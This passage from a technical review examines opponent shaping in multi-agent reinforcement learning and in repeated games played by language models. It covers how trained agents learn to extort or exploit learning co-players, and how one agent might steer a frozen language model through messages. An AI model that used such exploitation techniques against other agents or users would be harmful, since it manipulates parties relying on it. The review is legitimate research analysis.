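A network with about 62,000 weights, trained from scratch on one game, learned to adapt to a narrow family of opponents, whose fixed strategies depend only on the previous round. A best response to such an opponent needs no more memory than that, so the agent uses the rest of the history only to identify the opponent. Opponents that hold grudges for several rounds, change strategy halfway or also adapt would be harder to identify, and the experiments with static policies do not show whether the network would cope with them.

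The game also makes shaping easy to learn because it has only two moves, every move is visible, and the opponent can respond in the next round. Weis and colleagues report no results for a game like CleanUp-lite, where cooperation takes a sequence of moves. They suggest that their results may carry over to foundation models (large models trained on varied data) because such models already learn in context, but their experiments don't include any.

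The frozen learner had never faced an exploiter, so it may have been easy to exploit because of its training and not because it learns in context. Lee and colleagues trained new exploiters against DUOS, added them to its pool of opponents, and continued training. In matching pennies, this reduced DUOS's exploitability, a measure of how much a fresh exploiter can gain from it, from 0.376 to 0.144. DUOS updates a separate policy between matches, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to the frozen learner, but it shows that training against exploiters can make an adaptive agent harder to exploit. The extra training made no clear difference to DUOS's score in the prisoner's dilemma tournament.

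No independent group appears to have published a replication of these experiments. Lee and colleagues cite the work without testing it, but they did rebuild its predecessor, COALA-PG, for which no code is available. Their version learned to exploit naive learners, with returns of about 1.4 against a preset pass mark of 0.4. It did not reproduce the results of training in a mixed pool, scoring 0.035 on a measure where they required 0.5, and another attempt with the original number of optimiser steps also failed. This failure isn't evidence against the frozen-learner experiment, because the mixed pool contains naive learners that update their weights and the problem may come from the reconstruction.

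Reweighting with β = 0.01 seems far too weak to produce the rapid best responses that Weis and colleagues report. Against a constant defector, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating in the current round and doesn't change the opponent's later moves. One reweighting therefore raises the odds of defecting by only 1 per cent, and 30 of them would raise the probability from 50 to about 57 per cent. Perhaps the rewards are scaled up before this step, though the description of PPI mentions no scaling. Or the value 0.01 may belong to the penalty and not to β, in which case the agent would almost always choose the move with the higher simulated reward. Anyone trying to replicate PPI would have to settle this.

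Each exploiter trained against a single frozen network, so its success may not carry over to other opponents. For example, in tournaments that Lee and colleagues ran, their rebuilt COALA-PG agent, which had trained only against naive learners, came last of nine methods in the prisoner's dilemma, behind even the naive learner. In Chicken, two players get 3 each if both yield and 0 each if both refuse. M-FOS and Shaper had also trained only against naive learners, and when they met each other in this game, both mostly refused to yield and averaged 0.06 and 0.26 a round.

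## Why do agents that learn to extort each other end up cooperating?

Extortion earns reward only against an opponent that gives in. Two extortioners with the same factor of 3 each hold the other's average reward to a third of their own, so both averages must be 0. When they react as sharply as possible to each other's last move, each cooperates with probability 5/7 after the other has cooperated and never after the other has defected. Once both defect in the same round, neither cooperates again. If both open with cooperation, each cooperates an average of 3.5 times in 100 rounds, nearly always in the early rounds, and earns an average of 3.5 points.

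Yet both Google papers report that agents which had learned to extort became cooperative when they trained against each other. Two fixed extortion rules can't produce cooperation, so it must come from how training changes the rules.

### The best reply to an extortioner

Suppose two agents both cooperate in the first round. After that, each defects if the other defected in the previous round, and repays the other's cooperation with a fixed probability. Let p be the agent's repayment rate and q the opponent's. In a long game, the agent's expected total payoff is (1 + 2q − p)/(1 − pq), as long as pq is less than 1. The table gives the agent's total over 100 rounds.

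| Agent's repayment rate p | Opponent repays 0.4 | Opponent repays 0.6 | Opponent repays 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 17.9 |

The agent does best by never repaying an opponent that repays 40 per cent of the time, and by always repaying the other two. The best choice switches when the opponent's chance of repaying, q, passes one half, because the agent gives up 1 with each cooperative move and gets back 2 with probability q. The slope of the agent's total with respect to its own chance of repaying, p, is (2q − 1)(1 + q)/(1 − pq)², which is positive exactly when q is above one half.

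An extortioner of this kind always repays cooperation more than half the time, since otherwise its victim would gain nothing by cooperating. The rule that extorts a weaker learner therefore also gives a second extortioner a reason to repay more. When both agents are extortioners, each has this incentive, and it grows as the other repays more. When both repay with probability 0.6, an agent's payoff rises by about 0.8 points per unit increase in its repayment probability p. This slope is 42 at 0.9 and 2,400 at full repayment in a 100-round game. Training should therefore move slowly at first and then very fast.

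When repayment rates are below one half, the effect reverses, and two agents that rarely repay train each other until both always defect. Mutual pressure can therefore turn extortion into cooperation, but it can't get a pair out of defection unless something else first raises their repayment rates above one half.

### What naive learners add to the pool

In the first of the two papers, Meulemans and colleagues studied the mechanism with policies defined by five probabilities, so they could compute returns and gradients exactly. They first trained two agents against naive learners until both had learned extortion. When the two then trained against each other, their extortion policies turned into cooperative ones. The same happened when an agent trained against a copy of itself. They think this explains why Lu and colleagues' M-FOS agents had learned to cooperate under a schedule that began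 with naive opponents and gradually replaced them with copies of the agent.

In a mixed pool, each learning-aware agent follows a weighted average of two gradients, one from games against naive learners over their whole course of learning and one from games against another learning-aware agent. Across 32 random seeds, mixed pools reached cooperation, while pools of only learning-aware agents stayed at mutual defection.

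Agents trained to influence learners can't influence each other when each one's policy is just five fixed probabilities. A learning-aware agent updates its weights only after a whole chain of episodes, so with such a policy it plays the same way in every episode of the chain, and neither agent sees the other learn. The gradient then reduces to the ordinary one for a single game, and each agent in effect treats the other as fixed. The gradient therefore doesn't reflect that a constant defector would have taught its opponent to cooperate by reciprocating.

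Meulemans and colleagues tested whether mutual defection is stable in the mixed pool by computing the gradient for agents that never cooperate. The gradient gave an incentive to raise only one of the five probabilities, that of cooperating after a round in which the agent defected and the co-player cooperated. A constant defector sees only that outcome and mutual defection. Cooperating after the first rewards a learning co-player for cooperating, while cooperating after the second would reward it for defecting. This one non-zero gradient is enough to show that mutual defection is no longer a Nash equilibrium.

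Agents then started at about a 1 per cent chance of cooperating. They soon learned to shape naive learners but took longer to cooperate with each other, because naive learners give an agent no reason to open with cooperation. Once both agents returned cooperation, opening with it became worthwhile when they played each other, and they shifted abruptly to full cooperation.

Mutual tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium of the mixed pool either. Agents that started with strict tit-for-tat drifted away from it, because naive learners learn to cooperate faster against a slightly different policy. The agents' final policies still cooperated fully with each other. Training in this pool therefore favours a range of reciprocating strategies over any particular one.

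### Looking too far ahead

The same account explains why pairs of LOLA agents often cooperate, even though each assumes that the other is a naive learner. LOLA adds the co-player's next update to the agent's objective. Meulemans and colleagues tested a later version that can simulate several of the co-player's updates. They used exact gradients in the prisoner's dilemma and simulated between 1 and 20 updates, called look-ahead steps.

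The pair cooperated when trained with few steps but earned low rewards when trained with many. The low rewards came from two extortioners playing each other, though they look like the result of ordinary mutual defection. The researchers tested this by freezing an agent trained with 20 steps and training a new naive learner against it. The frozen agent extorted the learner into unequal cooperation.

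The number of simulated updates matters because LOLA starts its simulated learner from the other agent's current policy. After one or two updates, the learner still behaves much like the real opponent, so the gradient reflects both the chance to influence the opponent and the opponent's own extortion, which rewards cooperation. After 20 updates, the learner no longer behaves much like the real opponent, and the gradient reflects only the chance to exploit the learner.

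This suggests adding back the ordinary gradient against the opponent as it currently plays. Doing so improved the rewards of agents that looked many steps ahead. The weight on this gradient had to grow with the number of look-ahead steps, from zero at one or two steps to 25 per cent at three and 60 per cent at 20. Without it, looking further ahead made these agents worse partners, because they were predicting learning that the opponent wasn't doing.

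### Networks trained in mixed pools

The exact-gradient results depend on known policies and noiseless returns. Meulemans and colleagues also trained sequence models with COALA-PG, their policy gradient method for co-players that learn between episodes. In the prisoner's dilemma, they trained four learning-aware agents together. Each agent played a naive learner in 75 per cent of its games and one of the other three agents in the rest, without being told which kind of opponent it faced.

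The COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other and to extort the naive learners, so the networks had learned to distinguish the two kinds of co-player from the history. When the researchers removed the naive learners, cooperation failed, as the exact analysis predicts. It also failed in the mixed pool under the M-FOS rule and the batch-unaware policy gradient, which don't teach agents to shape naive learners. LOLA, which had access to the co-players' weights, did produce cooperation between the networks.

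Cooperation didn't require both agents to use COALA-PG, the better rule. In one run, a COALA-PG agent and an M-FOS agent trained against each other and against naive learners. They averaged 0.850 and 0.853 a round, close to the 1 that full cooperation earns, whereas M-FOS agents paired with each other defected. One agent that could shape its opponent was apparently enough to get the other to cooperate, at least when the weaker agent was also learning in a mixed pool.

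In CleanUp-lite, the river-cleaning game, three learning-aware agents again met naive learners in 75 per cent of their games. When they played each other, the COALA-PG agents earned more than agents trained with the other rules. They divided the cleaning more evenly, zapped each other less and kept the river cleaner. They also zapped less than in the runs where COALA-PG agents trained only against naive learners.

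In CleanUp-lite, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, each naive learner began as a copy of one of the current learning-aware agents, because learning the game from scratch takes too long. A chain contained only five episodes, so the learner was never more than a few updates away from the agent it copied. LOLA agents cooperate under the same condition. The naive learners may therefore have supplied some of both pressures, since they could be influenced and already played like the other learning-aware agents. The researchers report removing the naive learners only in the prisoner's dilemma, so the CleanUp-lite results show that the training method works in a harder game but not which ingredient was responsible.

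### The same mechanism inside one episode

In the mixed pool that Weis and colleagues used, random static policies replace the naive learners. Static policies can't be shaped, but they force the agent to adapt during play, which makes it exploitable by other learning agents. Each learning agent therefore fills both roles from the earlier paper. Others can influence it during a game, and it learns to influence them through its weight updates.

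On average over ten seeds, agents trained in this pool converged to cooperating with each other under both A2C and Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). Before they converged, when two learning agents played each other, each tried to extort the other in the opening rounds, and cooperation then increased over the rest of the game.

Two changes to the pool each led to mutual defection:

- In one, the agents played only against another learning agent. For PPI, the researchers also replaced the initial training data, which normally comes from games between random static policies, with random moves. The PPI result therefore combines two changes, but A2C has no such initial data, so its result isolates the effect of the pool.
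- In the other, the pool stayed the same but the agents learned at the start whom they faced. Against a static policy they received its five probabilities, and against a learning agent they received a row of zeros.

Surprisingly, giving agents more information can prevent cooperation. A network that knows its opponent's type can learn one way of playing against static policies and another against learning agents. The first needs no adaptation during the game, because the network already has the opponent's probabilities. The second is trained only in games between learning agents, as in the other pool where cooperation failed. An agent that doesn't know its opponent's type can't at first rule out that a learning opponent is a static policy, so it probes and adapts, and the opponent can influence what it concludes.

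Both results fit the proposed mechanism. They show that adaptation during play matters, but not that extortion is a necessary step toward cooperation. To test whether it is, Weis and colleagues took two agents that had learned to extort a frozen in-context learner and trained them against each other, with no static policies in the pool.

The PPI agents became more cooperative in two ways. During a game, each agent's attempts to extort the other led the other to cooperate more. Across training, weight updates reinforced this and moved both policies further towards cooperation. Two fixed extortion rules would have fallen to 0, but these agents were networks that still responded to the history of the game, so they could give way to each other before it ended.

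The A2C agents were less reliable. They moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs then fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Weis and colleagues blame unstable training, which they had not fixed by tuning A2C. The mechanism suggests another reason. Two agents that train only with each other have no static policies to keep them adapting and no naive learners to make reciprocating worthwhile. Both start out repaying more than half the time, but if one drifts below that, the pressure on its partner reverses, and nothing in the pair pushes them back up.

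The experiment lacks a comparison in which two agents skip the extortion stage and train against each other, starting from the policies that had learned to recognise static opponents. If that pair also learned to cooperate, responsiveness would explain the cooperation and extortion would be unnecessary. This is possible because an agent gains by cooperating with any opponent that repays more than half the time, whether or not the opponent learned to do so by exploiting another agent.

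### What kind of stable point the agents reach

Weis and colleagues give a partial theory of why cooperation between PPI agents would last. A PPI agent's model determines its behaviour, the behaviour of all the agents determines the data, and the agent then retrains its model on that data. In this theory, a predictive equilibrium is a point where this loop stops changing anything, because each agent's model already predicts the data as well as any model of its kind could.

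Such a point isn't guaranteed to exist for ordinary neural networks, because the best-fitting model may jump from one solution to another as the data changes. The paper proves that a local version exists, in which small changes to the weights wouldn't improve the predictions, and a mixed version, in which agents choose their models at random from a fixed distribution. Both proofs assume that the quantities involved change smoothly and that the weights stay within bounds. Neither shows that training will find such a point or that the agents will cooperate there.

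*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines a related idea, the subjective embedded equilibrium, for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each agent plays a best response to its own model of the world, and that model is correct about everything that actually happens but may be wrong about moves that nobody makes. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent must instead play a best response to what the others would really do, including after moves that never occur.

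Suppose two agents always defect, and each predicts that a single cooperative move would lower its reward by 1 point in every remaining round, when the other would actually respond by cooperating from then on. Both would be better off if either tried cooperating, but neither does, so neither gets the evidence that would correct its prediction. This is a subjective embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because either agent could raise its own reward by cooperating.

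The error matters less in simple settings. The game theorists Kalai and Lehrer proved that when agents treat themselves as separate from their environment, see every move and know their own payoffs, any such stable point in a repeated game produces the same sequence of moves as some Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium may still be a bad one, such as mutual defection. The guarantee no longer holds when agents must also learn what rewards to expect, as PPI agents do.

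Weis and colleagues prove that if PPI agents reach a predictive equilibrium with perfect predictions, the result is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. Their proof makes it optimal for each agent to keep playing as it does by assuming the agent believes any untried move would bring the worst possible reward for the rest of the game. Many patterns of play qualify under such pessimistic beliefs. For example, one agent could cooperate in every round while the other defects in every third, for average rewards of 1/3 and 4/3 per round, as long as both predict the pattern perfectly and hold these beliefs about leaving it.

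PPI also makes some of these points hard to leave. When reweighting, it multiplies the predicted probability of each move, so a probability of zero stays at zero, however good the move would be. Real training is less rigid, because networks rarely predict exactly zero and random static opponents keep producing unusual histories. The theory still explains how a stable point can persist, but the evidence that agents reach a cooperative one comes from the experiments.

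The embedded view contains another possible source of cooperation. If an agent's model covers both itself and an opponent much like it, the agent's own choice is evidence about what the opponent will choose. Two identical copies playing a single round could each take their own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate too, and both would earn 1 instead of the 0 they get at the only Nash equilibrium. In principle, PPI agents might benefit from something similar, because each uses one network to predict both its own moves and its co-player's. But A2C agents also cooperated in the mixed pool, and they don't predict their own moves to make decisions, so the result doesn't seem to depend on this kind of reasoning.

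### Is it a general route to cooperation?

Weis and colleagues present ordinary reinforcement learning with diverse co-players as a scalable path to cooperation, and the evidence gives this some support. Two quite different algorithms produced cooperation, and the ablations failed to produce it, as the theory predicts. The in-context result also repeats, with fewer specialized components, a pattern that the earlier paper found with exact gradients, LOLA and trained networks. But the in-context experiments cover only the prisoner's dilemma, and the same team did all of this work.

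Cooperation between copies of DUOS, the agent that Lee and colleagues built, is weak evidence about whether self-interested agents would learn to cooperate. When copies trained against each other, the researchers credited both with the average of their two rewards. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting on a cooperator therefore lowers the average from 3 to 2.5, so a copy gains nothing by it under that rule. These games made up 40 per cent of DUOS's training, with another 40 per cent against naive learners and 20 per cent against players that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. DUOS came first among the tournament entrants in games against copies of themselves.

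"Diverse co-players" also refers to specific mixtures, with 75 per cent naive learners in one paper and 50 per cent random policies in the other. Neither paper shows how cooperation changes with these shares. They should matter, because exploitable opponents pull an agent towards repaying less and extortioners pull it towards repaying more. Suppose an agent repays everybody at a single rate p. Half its opponents are the easily exploited in-context learner from the earlier 100-round example, and the other half are agents like itself. Against the first group, it loses about 94 points for each unit of p above one half. At a rate of 0.6, the second group's pressure to repay is about 0.8, which is negligible by comparison, and it outweighs the first group's only at rates above roughly 0.93. Such an agent would remain an extortioner. To do better, it has to tell the two groups apart during play,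 which the trained networks could do.

Cooperation here depends on agents being able to put similar pressure on each other. COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other but kept extorting naive learners in the same pool. Meulemans and colleagues chose not to train their agents against LOLA agents because they expected COALA-PG to extort those too. A LOLA agent does all its learning within one of the COALA-PG agent's long episodes, so the COALA-PG agent would see it learn many times, while the LOLA agent would never see its opponent learn. An agent that adapts faster than it can influence others, or that cannot see its opponent change, is likely to be exploited.

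The pressure to cooperate also weakens with more players. Suppose five players each choose whether to give up 1 point so that each of the other four gains 0.5. A cooperator gets back 0.5 from each player who reciprocates, so at least three must reciprocate before it comes out ahead. A single extortioner can make cooperation worthwhile for a lone opponent, but in this group one agent's threats and rewards are too small, so several agents have to become responsive at about the same time. Both papers' experiments have only two players in each game, even when the pool is larger. Until the in-context version is tested with larger groups and longer sequences of moves, the evidence supports a route to cooperation only between pairs of similar agents, provided that the training pool keeps them adapting.

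## Do large language models adapt to each other enough to be shaped?

Weis and colleagues suggest that their results carry over to foundation models. This requires that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to influence a co-player, and that the co-player moves towards its own best response during the game. Language models can learn to influence a co-player, although in the main demonstration the co-player learns by updating its weights, not in context. The language models tested as co-players so far often react to their partners, but mostly not by moving towards a best response.

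### Training a language model to shape

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) introduced ShapeLLM, which applies the meta-episodes of M-FOS and Shaper to language models. The shaper and its opponent both start as copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. In each round, a model reads a description of the game and replies with a single letter, such as C or D. It receives a penalty for any other reply.

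The two models play five games in parallel. Each game is a chain of five 20-round episodes. After every episode, the opponent updates its weights to increase its own reward, as a naive learner does. The shaper updates only at the end of the chain, on its total reward over the 100 rounds, so the opponent's first four updates can affect the reward the shaper trains on.

Unlike Shaper, Gemma has no running summary to carry from one episode to the next, so ShapeLLM puts the memory into the prompt. The shaper's prompt contains the outcome of the last round and a count of all earlier outcomes in the chain, for instance "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The counts keep the prompt short and show roughly how much of the chain is left, but they leave out the order of events. The opponent's prompt contains only the outcome of the last round, so it can react to that round but can't learn anything else in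 context.

The table gives average rewards per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

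In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and mutual defection earns each 1, while a lone defector earns 4 and its victim 0. A steady extortioner can average at most about 3.67 a round, because it has to leave its victim at least the 1 that constant defection would secure. The shaper averaged 3.96, which steady extortion can't explain, and its opponent averaged 0.10. These averages imply that the opponent cooperated in more than 99 per cent of rounds and the shaper in about 3 per cent. If the opponent had always defected against the same moves, it would have averaged about 1.1.

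A likely reason is that the opponent had almost stopped trying to defect. It updates on batches of 100 moves, and at its final rate of cooperation it defects about once in every four batches, so it has hardly any evidence of what defection would earn. The course of training fits this explanation. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally cut most of what remained. Garcia Segura and colleagues describe no reset of the opponent between chains, so the opponent seems to have kept its weights throughout training, whereas COALA-PG's naive learners started afresh in every meta-episode. ShapeLLM may therefore have learned to steer one learner over a single long history.

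The result held when the researchers varied the opponent's starting behaviour and the wording of the prompt, although the shaper earned only 3.50 with the payoffs in a table. They tuned the shaper's learning rate and some other settings separately for different games and opponents, which makes the method look more robust than it would be against an unfamiliar opponent. To test whether extra information alone could explain the shaper's success, they showed one of two naive learners the counts for the current episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both learners still ended up defecting.

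In the last two rows of the table, shaping benefited both players. In the stag hunt, two players earn 4 each if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Two naive learners ended up hunting hares in 90 per cent of runs, while the shaper led its opponent to hunt the stag in every run. In the last row, the shaper receives 6 for mutual cooperation instead of 3, so its best response to a cooperator is to cooperate. It led its opponent out of mutual defection, but only because the researchers had raised the shaper's payoff.

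*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the kind of co-player that in-context shaping needs. It trains Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method that rewards an agent for helping a co-player when their earlier play has gone well for the agent. Across eight training runs in the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents earned close to the full cooperative payoff with each other and with a player that always cooperated, and they defected against a player that always defected. In a harder game, Trust-and-Split, they cooperated with agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards and avoided exploitation by agents trained with ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning.

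A language model can therefore learn to tell partners apart by their moves during a game. This agent learned to reciprocate rather than to best-respond, which would mean defecting against a player that always cooperates. A shaper can gain from a reciprocator only by cooperating with it.

### Early evidence from repeated games

Most language models have had no such training, so Weis and colleagues' suggestion depends on how they play without it. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had several models play repeated two-move games against each other, against human-like strategies and against people. The models did well in games of the prisoner's dilemma family, where self-interested play works, and badly in games that require coordination. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) found that earlier models were unusually forgiving in the repeated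 prisoner's dilemma and retaliated less than people do. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, models responded less than people to what others did and often fell into a two-step cycle of their own making.

A model can be shaped in context only if it moves towards its best response over the course of a game, so retaliating more would not be enough by itself. The studies from 2026 allow a rough check of whether models adapt in this way.

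### Open models against extortionate and generous programs

*SODE* repeats the experiment of Hilbe and colleagues with five small open models in place of students. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of the four zero-determinant programs, two extortionate and two generous, and could read the whole history of the current game. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model cooperated with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones, and how much more often it cooperated after mutual cooperation than after the program had defected on it.

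| Model | Generous minus extortionate | After mutual cooperation minus after betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33 | 47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 2 | 9 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 7 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −12 | −28 |

The students in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment cooperated 33.5 points more with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones, almost the same difference as the DeepSeek model showed. *SODE* treats a large difference as a sign of successful adaptation. For shaping, it is closer to a sign of failure, because the player has not found its best response. A player that always cooperates with the stronger extortioner averages about 1.9 points a round, while one that always defects averages 1. Steady cooperation is also the best reply to the generous programs until the last round. A model that had worked out its best response would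 therefore cooperate with all four programs and show a difference close to zero in both columns.

Qwen3-8B punished the extortioners as the students did. The scores near zero don't identify best responders either, because a model that ignores its opponent gets the same scores. Steady cooperation with an extortioner would have produced payoffs clustered around a single point, but the payoffs of the Llama and Gemma models were widely scattered.

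Some of Qwen3-8B's written reasoning shows how it decided to defect. In one game it calculated that if its opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p this round and defecting earns 4p + 1, which is more for every p between 0 and 1. In round 14 it estimated p from the history at about 0.5 and reached the same conclusion. The estimate could not have changed the decision, because the calculation ignores any effect of the model's move on the opponent's later moves. A player that reasons this way resembles the no-regret learners described earlier, which nobody can extort or persuade to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

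The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt reminding the models that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total. The difference between Qwen3-8B's cooperation with generous and extortionate programs rose from 53 to 80 points, because the model now kept cooperating with the generous ones. The same sentence hardly changed the Llama model's play.

The models also differed in how they responded to reliably cooperative partners. *SODE* puts five copies of a model in a group, has every pair play ten rounds, and in some groups instructs two of the copies to keep cooperating. The other three then cooperated about 14 points more often when the model was Qwen3-8B and 12 points more when it was the DeepSeek model, but about 12 points less when it was Llama and 9 points less when it was Gemma. A shaper that cooperates early would gain from it with Qwen and DeepSeek but lose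 from it with Llama and Gemma.

### Newer models playing each other

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, paired six model configurations in every combination: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The models played four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with this report's payoffs, each raised by 1. In a single round, every model except GPT-4o defected almost always. When the same partners met repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one, average earnings rose from 7 to 59 per cent, on a scale where 0 is what universal defection earns and 100 is what universal cooperation earns.

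The models therefore take future rounds into account, as a best responder would. Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round between 70 and 90 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and found little change in cooperation. All these values are well above the 50 per cent at which cooperating with tit-for-tat becomes the better choice, so this isn't evidence that the models are rigid.

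Their games are poorly suited to detecting slow adaptation, though. Each game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round, so it lasted five rounds on average, and the prompt showed only the last three. The in-context learner in the earlier 100-round example took ten rounds to learn how its partner would respond. In games this short, a shaper that gives up points early would rarely have time to recover them, even against a model that adapts well.

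Cooperation was much lower when partners changed every round and each player could read its new partner's record. Earnings were 32 per cent of the way to the level of full cooperation, and 23 per cent when the record also covered the partner's earlier partners. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record yet, and they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against one that had just defected. A shaper could avoid punishment by cooperating, but would gain nothing from building a good reputation.

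When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who gradually switch to whichever model earns more, earnings under repeated play rose from 59 to 99 per cent. No model's behaviour changes, so the cooperation comes from replacing some models with others. This resembles the selection between agents in Krueger and colleagues' test more than the mutual pressure that Weis and colleagues describe.

### Scripted partners in a group of six

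In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared models' play with an exactly calculated best response. They tested one model from each of five providers (Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5), chosen as the kind a company might run in large numbers. Six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, then with probability p every player loses whatever it has kept. A player that gives 2 every round contributes an equal share of the target.

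In 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted partners, without being told that they were scripted. In some games the partners always gave nothing, so the group could not reach the target whatever the model did. In others they always gave 4, so the group reached it without the model's help. In both cases the best response is to contribute nothing. The model has no evidence of this at the start, so it might reasonably contribute for a few rounds to find out. But after about six rounds the history shows that no further contribution can affect the outcome. The table gives the average number of units each model contributed before and after that point.

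| Model | Before, partners give nothing | Before, partners give 4 | After, partners give nothing | After, partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Three of the models stopped giving once the outcome was certain, so they were following the game. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept giving. No belief about their partners could justify this, but some of it may be bad arithmetic, since the prompt didn't show the running total. The models played exactly optimally in only 186 of the 1,000 games, and in each of these the best response happened to be the equal share that most of the models give by default.

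For every model except Grok 4.20, the partners' behaviour explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in the model's contributions, and the size of the risk explained at most 5 per cent. For a perfect best responder, risk would have explained half. The paper's title therefore overstates the result a little, because these models do adapt to what their partners do, although they largely ignore what the outcome is worth.

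Some of that adaptation goes in the profitable direction. When Huynh and colleagues mixed different models in one group, Grok 4.20 gave far more than its share. Beside five copies of Grok, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 10.5 units on average, about half its usual 20, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also gave less than an equal share. Giving less makes sense in a game with a fixed target, where a partner's generosity makes one's own contribution unnecessary. But a shaper that teaches cooperation by repaying it needs a co-player that cooperates more when its partner is generous, so this group game can't show whether such shaping works.

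Being able to identify the better-paying plan did not make the models follow it either. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked whether giving an equal share throughout or giving nothing paid more on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but their contributions in the game itself stayed almost the same. A strongly risk-averse player might do the same, but risk aversion can't explain why four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero.

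### What an exploiter would find

None of these studies trains an exploiter against a language model with frozen weights, which would be the direct counterpart of Weis and colleagues' experiment. ShapeLLM's opponent keeps updating its weights, the extortioners in *SODE* and the partners in Huynh and colleagues' scripted games follow fixed rules, and *CoopEval* pairs models without training them against each other.

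The figures from *SODE* give a rough idea of what such training would produce. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cooperated 28 points more often after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. An agent training against it would earn more by defecting in the current round and would also make the model more likely to cooperate in the next. Even an agent with a step-myopic objective would learn to defect, because it would never have to give up immediate reward. Such an agent would also learn to exploit a model that cooperates whatever its partner does, and would have no reason to change what that model learns.

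Qwen3-8B has the opposite problem. Its difference of 93 points means it cooperated at least 93 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation and at most 7 per cent of the time after a betrayal. With *SODE*'s payoffs, an agent that defects on it once gains 2 points in that round and loses about 2.8 in the next. Training would therefore favour cooperation, as it does against tit-for-tat. An extortioner that returns cooperation only some of the time would do badly, because Qwen3-8B would retaliate after nearly every defection.

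Extortion works only on a co-player that keeps cooperating with a partner who repays 60 per cent of the time but stops if the partner never repays. The small networks that Weis and colleagues trained on random static policies behaved this way, but none of the language models clearly does. The *SODE* figures pool all four programs and all 30 rounds, though, so they would not show whether a model starts out retaliating and gives in later, as Wang and colleagues' students did over 500 rounds against a known program.

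### Influence through wording

Small changes to a prompt often changed the models' play more than a change in incentives did. Huynh and colleagues' original prompt never stated the player's goal. With that prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 20.9 of its 40 units at zero risk, where contributing only loses money. It gave 18.0 with neutral wording, and 0.3 when the researchers also added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from 20.0 to 1.4 under the same changes. Grok 4.20 barely changed, from 37.4 to 36.7, so not every model was this sensitive.

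While preparing their opponents, Garcia Segura and colleagues tried all 325 pairs of capital letters as names for the two moves in the prisoner's dilemma. Before any training, their model cooperated in the first round with probability 0.60 when the letters were H and K, and 0.12 when they were I and X, though the payoffs were identical. With N and Y, it cooperated 38 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation and 87 per cent after a betrayal, an even more perverse pattern than the Llama model's in *SODE*.

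A co-player couldn't use any of this in these experiments, because the researchers wrote the prompts and the players could only choose moves. When agents can exchange messages, a co-player's message becomes part of the history the model reads, so the policy gradient credits it in the same way as a move. An agent training against a frozen language model could learn to change the model's behaviour through messages alone, without ever rewarding or punishing the model's moves. Garcia Segura and colleagues name signalling and negotiation as the obvious extension of their work, and say that it could strengthen shaping, weaken it or change its character.

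## Does shaping within the episode erase the line between myopic and shaping agents?

An agent trained only on the return of a single game can learn to shape a co-player that learns in context. This makes it hard to say what "myopic" still rules out, and there are three possible answers.

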